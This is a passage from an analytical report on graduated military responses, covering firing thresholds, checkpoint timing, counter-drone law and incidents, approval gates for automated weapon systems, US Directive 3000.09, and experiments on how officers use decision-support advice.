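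The formula assumes that the captain must fire now or never, which is rarely true until the end of the action window. If the ship can wait another minute and still defend itself, holding fire for that minute does very little harm. If the harm of hitting an airliner is rated 99 and that of a minute's delay is rated 1, the threshold for firing is a 99% probability that the contact is hostile. Waiting becomes more harmful as the chances to act run out.

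The same reasoning explains why milder steps can come earlier. For a dazzler, $C_F$ is the harm it would do to an innocent driver, and $C_M$ is the harm it would prevent if the driver were an attacker. If these are 1 and 9, the dazzler is worth using when the probability that the driver is an attacker is above 10%. If it would stop only one attacker in three, it would prevent 3 units of harm per attacker on average, and the threshold would rise to 25%.

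Reaching a threshold does not authorise anyone to fire, and captains may disagree about the costs.

### Checkpoints and convoys

At a checkpoint, the whole series of steps may last only a few seconds. Suppose a car approaches at 80 km/h. Soldiers signal to it at 150 metres and will fire if it passes a line at 50 metres. The car covers those 100 metres in 4.5 seconds. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes firmly stops about 75 metres from the soldiers.

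A driver who takes 2.5 seconds longer to understand the signal brakes for only about half a second before crossing the firing line at nearly 70 km/h, and may look to the soldiers like a suicide bomber. If the soldiers had signalled at 300 metres, the same driver would have stopped about 170 metres away. Warning drivers is harder for a convoy, because it can't put signs along the road in advance and drivers may come upon it suddenly.

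An incident in Baghdad shows how hard it can be to establish what a driver noticed. On 4 March 2005, US soldiers blocking a road to the airport fired on a car carrying a newly freed hostage, an Italian journalist, and killed Nicola Calipari, the Italian intelligence officer escorting her. US investigators concluded that the soldiers had used a spotlight, a laser pointer and warning shots before firing at the car. Italian investigators criticised the lack of signs warning drivers about the roadblock.

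Such mistakes appear to have been common in Afghanistan. In March 2010, military officials in Kabul told the New York Times that troops firing from convoys and at checkpoints had killed 30 Afghans and wounded 80 since the previous summer. None of the victims had proved to be a danger.

If the count included everyone the troops hit in these encounters, attackers were probably a very small share of it, far below the 90% in the example. But troops may have counted the attackers they shot separately, as enemy casualties. The figures also omit drivers who stopped after a warning, so they can't show how often the earlier steps worked.

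### NATO's studies of intermediate force

In *Intermediate Force Capabilities*, Dobias and Christensen (2023) reviewed about twenty years of NATO research into measures between mere presence and lethal force. The NATO researchers define intermediate force as force that is not meant to kill and only temporarily weakens or stops its target. The capabilities include dazzlers, vehicle-stopping devices, jamming, cyber operations and information campaigns.

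| Research | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements study | 37 scenarios, assessed in two seminar wargames | 34 requirements, such as warning people and stopping vehicles |
| Validation study, 2014–2017 | Lessons from Iraq and Afghanistan, wargames and two live experiments | More time to decide, greater mission success, and less unintended damage and risk to troops |
| Concept study, from 2019 | Four main wargames and two on information operations | Benefits in managing escalation, especially from mobile directed-energy devices |

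The validation study, the most relevant to checkpoints, found benefits there as well as on patrols, in searches and when boarding ships. One live experiment was at sea and the other on land. In the land experiment, the evaluators reported more ways to warn people and a significantly lower likelihood of unintended damage. Dobias and Christensen give no effect sizes, so readers can't tell from their review how many seconds a dazzler gained or how many shootings it might have prevented.

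The wargames covered situations from guarding a port to fighting on land. In the last game, NATO players had to evacuate civilians through a contested port as a war began. Without intermediate capabilities, they could either do nothing or use lethal force. They chose to do nothing, and NATO countries eventually had to accept the adversary's conditions. The outcome illustrates why intermediate capabilities matter, but it comes from a single game and depended on the choices of the players and the people running it.

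In the games, batons, tear gas and rubber bullets gave an impression of excessive force, caused unintended escalation, and supported the adversary's claim that NATO was oppressing ethnic minorities. Directed-energy devices did better, including one that uses millimetre waves to make people move away. However, the versions that performed best were hypothetical mobile ones, and opponents could defeat even long-range devices by staying out of range. The games also suggested that forces should tell the public in advance that such devices do no permanent damage.

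Dobias and Christensen helped carry out some of the research they reviewed, and they acknowledge that tabletop games are poor at comparing particular devices or modelling small units. The evidence supports having some intermediate options, but it is much weaker on which option a system should recommend to a soldier who has four seconds to act.

### The steps against a drone

A drone has nobody on board to hear a warning, and its operator may be several kilometres away. The usual steps are to detect the drone, identify it, find its operator, jam it or take control of it, and finally shoot it down.

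Radar can detect small drones but may confuse them with birds. Cameras can help confirm what the object is. Radio receivers can pick up the link between a drone and its operator, but they cannot detect a drone that follows a preset route without transmitting.

Identification is difficult because most flights are harmless. According to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026), Americans had registered more than a million drones by December 2024, and most drone activity is legal. Funk and Toropin's *Our heads are exploding* (2026) reported that officials counted more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the Mexican border in the last six months of 2024, or nearly 150 a day.

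Most registered drones must broadcast a signal called Remote ID, which gives the drone's identity and position and helps locate the operator. A missing signal is ambiguous, like an unanswered radio call. An attacker would probably switch Remote ID off, but a hobbyist may have an old drone or faulty equipment.

Finding a drone's operator makes a warning possible. A police officer can ask a hobbyist to land, and may discover that someone suspected of spying is photographing a house for sale. This can take several minutes, though, and the operator may be across a border.

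Jamming blocks a drone's control link or its satellite navigation. Depending on its programming, the drone may then hover, land, fly home or carry on. A drone that flies home may lead police to its operator, but one that lands may bring an explosive down among people. Jamming the control link won't stop a drone that follows a preset route or receives commands through a fibre-optic cable. Taking control of a drone lets the defender choose where it lands, but only if the defender's equipment can imitate the operator's commands.

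The last step against an intruding drone may involve bullets, lasers, microwaves or a small drone that rams it. Wreckage can fall on people, and a laser beam that misses its target can travel far beyond it. Vincent (2026) explained in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* that jamming may disrupt the radar, communications and GPS of passing airliners.

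The order of severity of counter-drone measures depends on where they are used. Near a busy airport, jamming a drone could endanger more people than ramming it over an empty field. A system with one fixed list of steps for every base would not account for this.

### Software that recommends a countermeasure

US forces have used Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control (FAAD C2), an Army system built by Northrop Grumman, to combine sensor data and direct defences. The U.S. Army's *Army selects countermeasures against drones* says officials narrowed a longer list to seven defensive systems and one command system. The general in charge of the Pentagon's counter-drone office later said FAAD C2 would be the basis of the joint effort, according to Defense Daily.

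In 2024 Northrop announced an upgrade called the Advanced Battle Manager, which recommends the best available weapon for each target and tries to avoid hitting friendly aircraft. The company told Breaking Defense (2024) that the software could produce a plan in under a quarter of a second. That speed would help against a swarm, but the operator still needs time to check whether the targets are hostile.

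The Army has since selected software from Anduril, a defence technology company, for counter-drone fire control. According to Defense-Aerospace's *Anduril Wins Army Counter-UAS Fire-Control Competition*, the software combines tracks from radar, cameras and radio receivers, calculates how to hit each target, and "recommends or assigns" a countermeasure. It also records the outcomes for later analysis. When the software assigns a countermeasure rather than recommending one, it has already made a choice that an operator may have to reverse.

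Officials planned to add the software to the existing network gradually because a sudden switch could leave gaps in coverage. Anduril's Lattice platform also featured in a September exercise, which Vincent (2026) covered in *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*.

Decision-support systems are most useful for assigning weapons once someone has decided that a drone is a threat. Before that, the operator needs different prompts, such as to check a list of friendly flights or send a patrol to find the pilot.

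### Authority and airspace in the United States

Many counter-drone measures could be crimes without special authority. U.S. federal law prohibits damaging aircraft, and intercepting a drone's control signals may break wiretapping law. For the military, the main exception is section 130i of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*. It lets the Secretary of Defense authorise trained personnel to protect certain sites and assets in the United States, including those connected with nuclear deterrence and missile defence.

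| Step | What section 130i permits | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and identify | Tracking the drone, including by intercepting its control signals | Privacy protections; deletion of intercepted records within 180 days, with exceptions |
| Warn the operator | Warnings by physical, electronic or radio means | Forces must consider this before the later steps, when practicable |
| Jam or take control | Disrupting or taking over the drone without consent | Action necessary to mitigate a threat to a covered site or asset |
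| Shoot down | "Reasonable force" to disable, damage or destroy the drone | The same, with consideration for injury and property damage |

Forces may skip the warning if giving it would endanger people, help the operator escape, lead to the destruction of evidence or seriously jeopardise an investigation. The authority expires at the end of 2030.

The Pentagon must coordinate with the Department of Transportation and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it issues guidance or otherwise implements the law in ways that might affect aviation. This requirement covers every step, including detection if the equipment could interfere with aircraft. Funk and Toropin report that the military must also formally notify the FAA when it takes any counter-drone action in US airspace. Notifying the FAA after a shot can help controllers redirect aircraft, but it can't correct a mistaken identification.

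Within these limits, commanders have considerable freedom. *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet from the Department of War (also known as the Department of Defense), describes guidance that the Secretary signed on 8 December 2025. The guidance lets commanders defend sites beyond the fence, counts unauthorised surveillance as a threat, and deliberately avoids detailed engagement criteria. Commanders had 60 days to write procedures for their bases. This flexibility suits different places, but designers can't build a single national checklist from the guidance, so a system would need each base's local procedures.

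Other agencies act under separate laws. The Justice and Homeland Security departments have similar powers until September 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and the Evolving Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS) Landscape*. Congress has also extended similar powers to state and local police, with conditions, as the service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains. Several agencies with separate authority to act may therefore be watching the same drone.

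### Two mistakes near El Paso

In February 2026, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) used a military laser near El Paso, Texas, against what it believed was a Mexican cartel's drone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed the surrounding airspace, initially for ten days, but reopened it within hours (Michigan Public, 2026). Sources told Funk and Toropin that CBP had not coordinated with the FAA.

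Accounts of the target differ. TWZ's *Airspace closure over laser weapon use a glaring example of drone defense* cites multiple reports that it was a Mylar balloon, and the Washington Examiner's *FAA again closes Texas airspace after military shoots down CBP drone* mentions party balloons. According to Funk and Toropin, the laser hit nothing.

About two weeks later, the military used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone near Fort Hancock, about 80 km southeast of El Paso. Lawmakers said the drone belonged to CBP. The FAA closed more airspace, but the closure did not affect commercial flights. A shared list of CBP's flights or a call to the agency might have prevented the mistake, but a faster weapon recommendation would not have.

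Officials then tried to reduce the risks. Ding (2026) reported in *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico* that the two agencies would test the laser together. Gallegos (2026) reported in *El Paso drone operators impacted by new FAA drone restrictions* that in October the government restricted drone flights up to 400 feet above the ground in a strip extending 1.15 miles north of the border. If hobbyists obey the restriction, a drone inside the strip is more likely to be a smuggler's, but this doesn't solve the problem of recognising another agency's drone.

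### The November 2026 memo and agreement

On 5 November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a corrected version of a September memo on counter-drone approvals. Officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, a Pentagon-led team that coordinates counter-drone work (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

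The correction mostly concerned which lawyers handle reviews. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that the September version had already told officials to treat delays as operational risks.

Newsroom America's *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) lists the September memo's main requirements. Officials must explain every denial in writing. If they don't act within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the necessary information. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

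The memo leaves section 130i and the rules for operational use unchanged. It therefore puts direct pressure on officials who approve equipment, radio frequencies and safety measures, rather than on a soldier deciding whether to shoot at a particular drone.

Four days later, the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice announced an agreement on testing and deploying counter-drone equipment. The FAA will quickly assess the safety of proposed systems, share data on unsafe conditions and recommend ways to reduce the risk. It can also take its own protective measures, including restricting airspace.

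The government has not published the agreement. An FAA official said the reviews would eventually produce a list of approved technologies (Vincent, *Counter-UAS task force turns to Intelligence Community for input on real-world threat*, 2026). The FAA had already completed a safety assessment of the military's laser (Newsroom America, *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace*, 2026).

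### Pressure towards action

The first argument for the memo is that lacking a suitable defence is dangerous. An Associated Press analysis cited by Newsweek found that more than 115 drone or missile strikes claimed by Iran or its allies damaged or destroyed structures at 26 sites with US equipment through August 2026. If approval for a jammer takes months, a base may have to choose between watching a drone and shooting at it. Faster approval could therefore allow a more gradual response, as NATO's last wargame suggests.

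Officials may also have a personal reason to delay. Investigators can trace an approval to the official who gave it if the device interferes with an airliner, but may find it harder to show that an unanswered request mattered if a drone later attacks. Recording how long requests go unanswered makes the harm caused by delay visible.

Supporters can also point to results at the U.S.-Mexico border. Military officials said a laser took down 11 drones in less than two weeks, while the number of drones probing the border fell by 75%, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%*. The fall may show deterrence, but two weeks is a short period, and smugglers could have paused or moved elsewhere.

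The main objection is that the memo puts pressure on only one side of the decision. If officials come to count sparing an attacker as 3 instead of 1 in the cost formula, while hitting an innocent contact still counts as 9, the threshold falls from 90% to 75%. In the earlier example, a single unanswered call was enough to reach 75%. The lower threshold is an improvement if officials had been underestimating the danger, but a mistake if they had judged it correctly. The memo concerns approvals rather than individual shots, but commanders might reasonably infer that their superiors want them to act.

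Brigadier General Matt Ross, who leads the task force, has warned that it is easy to "confuse a sense of vulnerability with a sense of threat". A base may have no defence against drones and still face little risk of attack. An FBI official described a national plan that accounts for the worst uses of a drone, including carrying explosives or a harmless payload that starts a stampede. Planning for the worst case is sensible when deciding what equipment to buy, but it doesn't show how likely the drone overhead is to be an attacker.

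Faster reviews could also miss local dangers. A jammer that is safe in a desert may disrupt navigation near an airport. The memo allows a new safety review when a material change creates a new risk, but officials would have to recognise such a change within the time they have. The FAA's power to restrict airspace offers some protection, although the closure at El Paso led airlines to cancel flights.

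As another check, Section 130i requires the Pentagon to publish reports on its counter-drone activities, including whether forces improperly seized, damaged or destroyed drones. But delayed requests go to the task force as a "risk of inaction", while a mistaken shot may appear months later in a report to Congress. The task force could record both together, so that officials see how long a laser took to approve and how many friendly drones it has shot down.

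## Who must approve each step, and how fast

The Pentagon's counter-drone memo deals with approvals that take weeks, but once a contact is approaching, a crew may have only seconds to get consent for the next step. An approval gate is a point where the system must wait for a named person's consent before a step goes ahead. Too many gates can delay a well-timed recommendation until it is useless, while having too few can leave the decision to shoot to criteria someone entered earlier that day.

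### Consent, veto and acting alone

A system that can carry out steps itself may wait for a person's consent before each step, act unless a person vetoes the step, or act alone within limits that people set beforehand. Military writers often call these arrangements human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. The question of who must approve each step hardly arose with the TADMUS prototype, because the software only advised and the crew carried out every step. It arises once engineers connect such software to a radio, a jammer or a missile launcher.

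Consent and veto differ most when nobody responds, because a system that needs consent does nothing, while one that acts unless vetoed goes ahead.

The Aegis air-defence system can work in several ways. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes four modes in the book *Army of None* (2018):

| Aegis mode | What the system does | What a person does |
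|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks contacts | Controls the engagement directly |
| Semi-automatic | Works out how to hit a track that the operator has designated | Decides whether to fire |
| Automatic SM | Starts the engagement process for any track that meets preset criteria | Takes a deliberate action to fire |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets preset criteria | Intervenes to stop it |

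"SM" stands for Standard Missile, the ship's main air-defence weapon. The crew loads the criteria, called doctrine statements, in advance. A separate key-operated switch blocks launches in every mode.

Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, has a semi-automatic mode that needs an operator's consent to fire and an automatic mode that fires unless the operator intervenes. A battery can use the automatic mode for ballistic missiles and the semi-automatic mode for aircraft. This protects aircraft only if the battery can tell them from missiles, which Patriot failed to do in 2003.

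The same idea can apply to each step of a graduated response. An invented arrangement for a ship in peacetime might look like this:

| Step | Who may order it | Form of control |
|---|---|---|
| Check airline schedules and other ships' data | Operator | System acts alone |
| Radio query | Operator | System acts unless vetoed |
| Warning | Tactical action officer | Consent |
| Fire-control radar | Captain, unless headquarters has reserved it | Consent |
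| Jamming | Captain or headquarters, because it affects other users | Consent |
| Firing at an aircraft | Captain in self-defence, otherwise headquarters | Consent |
| Firing at an incoming missile | Tactical action officer, under the captain's standing orders | Veto, once the captain has selected that mode |

Even the automatic query needs some care, because silence on a channel the pilot can't hear may later count as evidence for shooting.

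Some steps also change what approval later steps need. The sample plan in the Response Manager included switching the ship's close-in gun to automatic. The gun does not fire at that moment, but the officer who clicks "Do it" may be giving the last human approval before it does.

### Delegation and pre-authorisation

A US captain who sees a hostile act or hostile intent can defend the ship without anyone's permission. Other officers aboard may still need the captain's approval, so a tactical action officer may have to wake the captain and explain the situation. Headquarters must approve a step if it has reserved that decision, as it may for the use of fire-control radar, or if the force would go beyond self-defence. An allied captain with narrower self-defence rules may need headquarters' approval more often.

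A captain can delegate authority for a step to the tactical action officer but remains responsible for how the officer uses it. Pre-authorisation is consent given in advance for a type of action under stated conditions. For example, a captain might allow the officer on watch to fire at any incoming missile without asking. Loading a doctrine statement and selecting Auto-Special gives much the same consent to a machine.

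Pre-authorisation moves human judgement to an earlier and usually calmer moment, when a lawyer may be available, but whoever gives it has to imagine the encounter. An officer on watch with a badly worded standing order can notice that a track displayed as a missile is taking off from a civilian airport, whereas Aegis in Auto-Special will fire if the track meets the criteria.

Whether automatic fire is sensible also depends on how common attacks are. In the earlier peacetime example of one surprise attack and ten false reports, only one automatic shot in eleven would be at an attacker. During a war there might be 50 real attacks for the same ten false reports, and five shots in six would be at attackers. If losing the ship and destroying an innocent aircraft are equally bad, firing is justified only when the chance that the target is an attacker exceeds 50%, so automatic fire would be right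 in the war but badly wrong in peacetime.

### Working back from the last decision

To find out when to ask for approval, the crew can work backwards. If the decision is due at range $r$, the contact closes at speed $v$ and approval takes time $T$, the crew must ask by the time the contact reaches

$$R_{\text{ask}} = r + vT.$$

In the example that began with a contact at 80 miles, the radio query was due at 50 miles, the warnings at 40 and 30, and the last decision at 20. At 480 knots the contact covers 8 miles a minute, or 12 miles during a 90-second approval. To have approval by 20 miles, the crew must request it by 32 miles, before the second warning. At 960 knots the contact covers 24 miles in the same time, so the crew must request approval by 44 miles, before the first warning.

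| Approval takes | Ask by, at 480 knots | Ask by, at 960 knots |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 22 miles | 24 miles |
| 30 seconds | 24 miles | 28 miles |
| 90 seconds | 32 miles | 44 miles |
| 3 minutes | 44 miles | 68 miles |

The crew therefore has to request permission to fire before it has finished checking whether it should. At 960 knots, the contact flies from 50 miles to 44 in 22.5 seconds. If a query takes 20 seconds to send and the pilot needs 30 to reply, the crew sends the request before the pilot can answer even the first call. The officer who receives it would know the contact's speed and course but almost nothing about how it responds to calls.

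Relying on the average delay is also risky. If approval usually takes 90 seconds but one request in ten takes three minutes, a crew that asks at 32 miles will get its answer too late one time in ten. And if the contact doubles its speed just after the request, it will reach 20 miles in 45 seconds, halfway through the usual wait.

A slow contact can leave less time for approval than a fast one if the radar detects it at a shorter distance. A drone flying at 200 km/h covers 3 km in 54 seconds, so a 90-second approval comes too late if the radar first detects the drone at that distance. A missile flying at 300 metres per second takes 83 seconds to cover 25 km.

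### Ways to shorten the wait

The simplest remedy is to request approval earlier, but this produces unnecessary requests. If only one in 50 aircraft that come within 44 miles continues to 20 miles, headquarters would receive 50 requests for every one it needed, and its staff might stop reading them carefully. It is better to tell headquarters about the contact at the first query and send each new fact as it arrives, so that the officer there has less to read when the request comes.

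Delegating the decision to someone closer usually saves more time. If the captain is standing beside the operator and needs 15 seconds to decide, the crew can wait to ask until the aircraft is 22 miles away. The crew can send the second warning at 30 miles, and the pilot's time to reply will run out at about 23 miles, so the captain will know how the pilot responded, if at all, before deciding. However, headquarters may have information the ship lacks. Near Fort Hancock, for instance, moving the decision closer to the laser would not have told anyone whose drone it was.

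Conditional approval keeps headquarters involved without making the crew wait for a decision at the last moment. When the aircraft is 44 miles away, headquarters might permit the crew to engage it if it comes within 20 miles, is still descending and has failed to answer both warnings on a channel that the crew knows is working. The crew must be able to observe every condition, and the permission should lapse after a few minutes, or at once if new evidence suggests that the aircraft is an airliner. Otherwise, the crew may act on permission that headquarters would already have withdrawn.

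Slowing the contact's approach sometimes gives the crew more time too. If the pilot agrees to turn 60 degrees off the direct line, the closing speed falls from 480 knots to 240, and the crew can delay its request until the aircraft is 26 miles away. But the crew is worried about the pilots who refuse. Turning the ship away at 30 knots gains almost nothing against an aircraft, because it only cuts the closing speed to 450 knots and moves the deadline from 32 miles to about 31. Against a motorboat approaching at 40 knots, the same turn cuts the closing speed to 10 knots and makes the remaining time four times as long.

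### When nobody answers

Every approval step needs a rule for what the system does if the approver doesn't answer. The system can go ahead with a query or a check of flight schedules, because these steps do little harm and delay wastes time. It should not fire at an unidentified aircraft in peacetime without an answer. The captain should use pre-authorisation to settle in advance how the system responds to a missile already heading for the ship, so that the response doesn't depend on someone answering in time.

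If a system waits for consent from a distant headquarters, an attacker can stop the defence by jamming the link. If it fires unless headquarters objects, jamming the link prevents headquarters from stopping an attack on an innocent aircraft. The safer design passes an unanswered request to the next person with authority, preferably someone on the same ship. The display should also distinguish "denied" from "no answer", because a captain who loses contact with headquarters still has the right of self-defence.

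### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. The wording does not specify what level is appropriate, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for not clarifying this when it revised the 2012 version. An annotated copy from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) describes the phrase as a centrepiece of the US position in United Nations talks, which helps explain why officials kept it unchanged.

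The amount of scrutiny depends on what the weapon does:

| Type of weapon system | Definition | Review by senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only targets or specific groups that an operator has selected | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can stop it | Not required for defending crewed ships and bases, or deployed uncrewed craft, against equipment such as missiles; otherwise generally required |
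| Autonomous without such supervision | Selects and engages targets itself once activated | Required before development and again before fielding, with an exception for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

A system that acts unless vetoed counts as autonomous. Aegis in Auto-Special would fit the exemption for defending a crewed ship if the crew uses it to intercept urgent or massed attacks. The exception for non-lethal force could let an automatic drone jammer avoid senior review, even though jamming near an airport may endanger airliners. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review.

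The directive also limits how broadly an operator can select targets in advance. An officer who approves engaging a particular flight of four enemy aircraft has selected a specific group, so the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the officer lets the system engage any aircraft of that model, the weapon is autonomous. A system that can't finish an engagement within the time and area its operators intended must stop or request further input, which is a sensible default when operators don't respond.

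The directive binds the Defense Department and its forces. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that it doesn't apply to the CIA, and that the United States has no government-wide policy for such weapons in law enforcement or border control. This lack of a policy would extend to Customs and Border Protection, which used the military laser near El Paso.

The directive mostly does not apply to systems that only make recommendations, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. A separate program that advises a captain to send a warning, for example, is exempt. But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that points out potential targets, ranks them or times the shot. The directive could therefore cover a recommendation from the weapon's own console but not the same recommendation from a laptop beside it.

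### The directive in late 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, on artificial intelligence (AI) in national security. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), it replaced a Biden-era memorandum and put speed of adoption ahead of caution. The memorandum gave the Secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. No updated text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the policy.

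People disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing terms rather than replacing them. For a decision-support system, the important boundary is between selecting a target and suggesting one. A display that offers a single option and a ten-second countdown is formally a suggestion, but it leaves the operator little choice.

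Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a provision in the House version of the annual defence bill that would extend the directive to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on force, including advice on engagements. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender supported oversight but worried that officials would be slow to loosen the limits as the technology improved.

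In the Senate version, by contrast, Senator Mark Kelly's provision would write the 2023 policy into law, a June article in Small Wars Journal (2026) reports. This would make the directive harder for the Pentagon to weaken but would not by itself extend it to systems that only make recommendations. The Senate committee also wanted a repository of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A separate bill on Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's website, U.S. Senate (2026), lists "military decision support in time-sensitive operations" as a use that the Secretary could designate as high-consequence. Congress had not finished the defence bill by early December.

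Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which needs legislation, to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and that the command should begin initial operations by 1 October. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces quickly and cheaply. The published wording doesn't specify who would approve an engagement, but a command that fields many more drones will put more pressure on every approval step.

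### When approval becomes a formality

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts that commanders may use software to inform decisions on force. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, it insists that people must make the legal judgements, such as whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm, and it is especially cautious about tools that recommend a course of action. One danger is that a system merges judgements that different people used to make, so the last person can only accept or reject the whole plan, which the ICRC calls a "rubber stamp". It wants users to have time to think and to be able to check the output against another source.

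A staged response partly addresses this concern because it breaks the plan into separate decisions. A captain who has ordered the query and received no reply knows more than one who first sees the case at the "Engage" step. This benefit disappears if the early steps run automatically and the captain sees only the result.

Supporters of faster delegation reply that insisting on approval can also lead to deaths. A July essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that a bill on autonomous weapons exempted missile defence, where some attacks move too fast for a person to approve each shot. The essay argues that once lawmakers accept this, they have to ask which missions need approval at the time and which can rely on limits a commander sets in advance. Swarms of cheap drones could increase the number of missions that rely on preset limits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger*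 (2026) also acknowledges a serious case for autonomy, but warns about its spread from narrow air-defence roles into cities and ground combat, where civilians are harder to distinguish.

Many officers support AI advice but don't want to give up the final decision. Retired General Joseph Votel told Task & Purpose that AI should help select targets because it can search far more data than people can. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula drew the line between AI that supports the steps leading to a strike and AI that controls them. Newswav reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, has promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

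Critics doubt that this promise is enough. On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House of Representatives body that cannot pass legislation, held a hearing in Washington on military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, none of them a serving Pentagon official. They came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

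Part of the critics' argument is that requests can arrive faster than one officer can review them. If a request arrives every 30 seconds and a careful review takes a minute, then after ten minutes 20 requests have arrived and the officer has dealt with ten. The officer can let the rest wait, get help, or spend half as long on each request. A system that records unanswered requests but not hasty approvals will encourage shorter reviews.

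Just Security warns that automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, can also weaken formal controls in practice. Testing the software alone won't reveal this effect. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that current evaluations show little about how people use AI under time pressure and within a hierarchy.

Slower human decisions can also be wrong. Ramos (2026) argues for human judgement in *We Shot the Wrong People*, which opens with a Ranger platoon twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, but concedes in the title how badly that judgement can fail. The useful comparison is between how a rushed person decides with the system and how the same person decides without it.

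### Planned strikes and approaching threats

Much of the public argument concerns planned strikes, in which staff choose a target and decide when to attack it. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes the usual process in six phases: setting objectives, developing and ranking targets, analysing the available weapons, assigning forces, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. Decision-support software can now influence several of these phases. Dorsey objects to treating the software as a tool whose errors a person will catch, because it may already have shaped what that person considers and reduced a judgement about civilian harm to a number.

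CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* reports that forces struck some 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 US war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds. Each target could have received a much longer review, since ten officers working in parallel would have had over 14 minutes per target, and staff may have reviewed many targets weeks before. A strike on a girls' school killed at least 157 people, and later reporting suggests that outdated intelligence, rather than AI, was probably responsible. An officer who checked the recommendation against the same old file would have approved it however long the review took, so a recent photograph would have been more useful than another approval.

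Planners can usually wait for that photograph. If a building will still be there tomorrow, another hour of checking does little harm, and the ICRC cites "tactical patience" as a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. Missile defence is therefore a poor reason to approve planned strikes faster.

Waiting becomes more dangerous as an aircraft approaches, so the defending crew has limited time to decide. But the crew can question the pilot and watch what the aircraft does, which planners targeting a building can't. A mobile missile launcher combines features of both cases. It may drive away or fire within minutes, and the officer approving a strike needs to know which is more likely, because the force may find the launcher again if it leaves, but only air defences can protect the people under the missile once it fires.

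## Experiments on how people use staged advice

An officer who must approve each step may catch bad advice or approve whatever the system recommends. Experiments can help show which is more likely, and whether good advice helps a crew act in time. Navy researchers ran several of these experiments during the TADMUS programme in the 1990s, and others have since tested cadets and soldiers with newer kinds of advice.

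### What crews got wrong without the prototype

Hutchins and colleagues first measured how well officers did with existing displays. Six pairs, each a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, handled four scenarios of about 25 minutes in a simulated Aegis combat centre. Navy personnel working with the researchers filled the other four roles. The pairs carried out only half of the actions the rules of engagement (ROE) required. They also made an average of 14 errors, apparently per scenario, that could have caused deaths or serious political embarrassment.

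Most of the officers' errors were omissions of the kind the Response Manager's designers wanted to prevent, such as never sending a required warning. Officers forgot whether they had already warned or illuminated an aircraft, and how it had responded. Some dismissed an aircraft as harmless because it had passed its closest point of approach, although it could still hit the ship with a missile.

Officers also took steps they shouldn't have taken. Wrong warnings made up 29% of the errors that the researchers attributed to losing track of the situation. In most of these, the aircraft was still inside its own country's airspace, or the crew used the wrong level of warning. Two pairs each engaged a fighter after skipping earlier steps. One pair hadn't established what the aircraft was, and the other hadn't warned or illuminated it.

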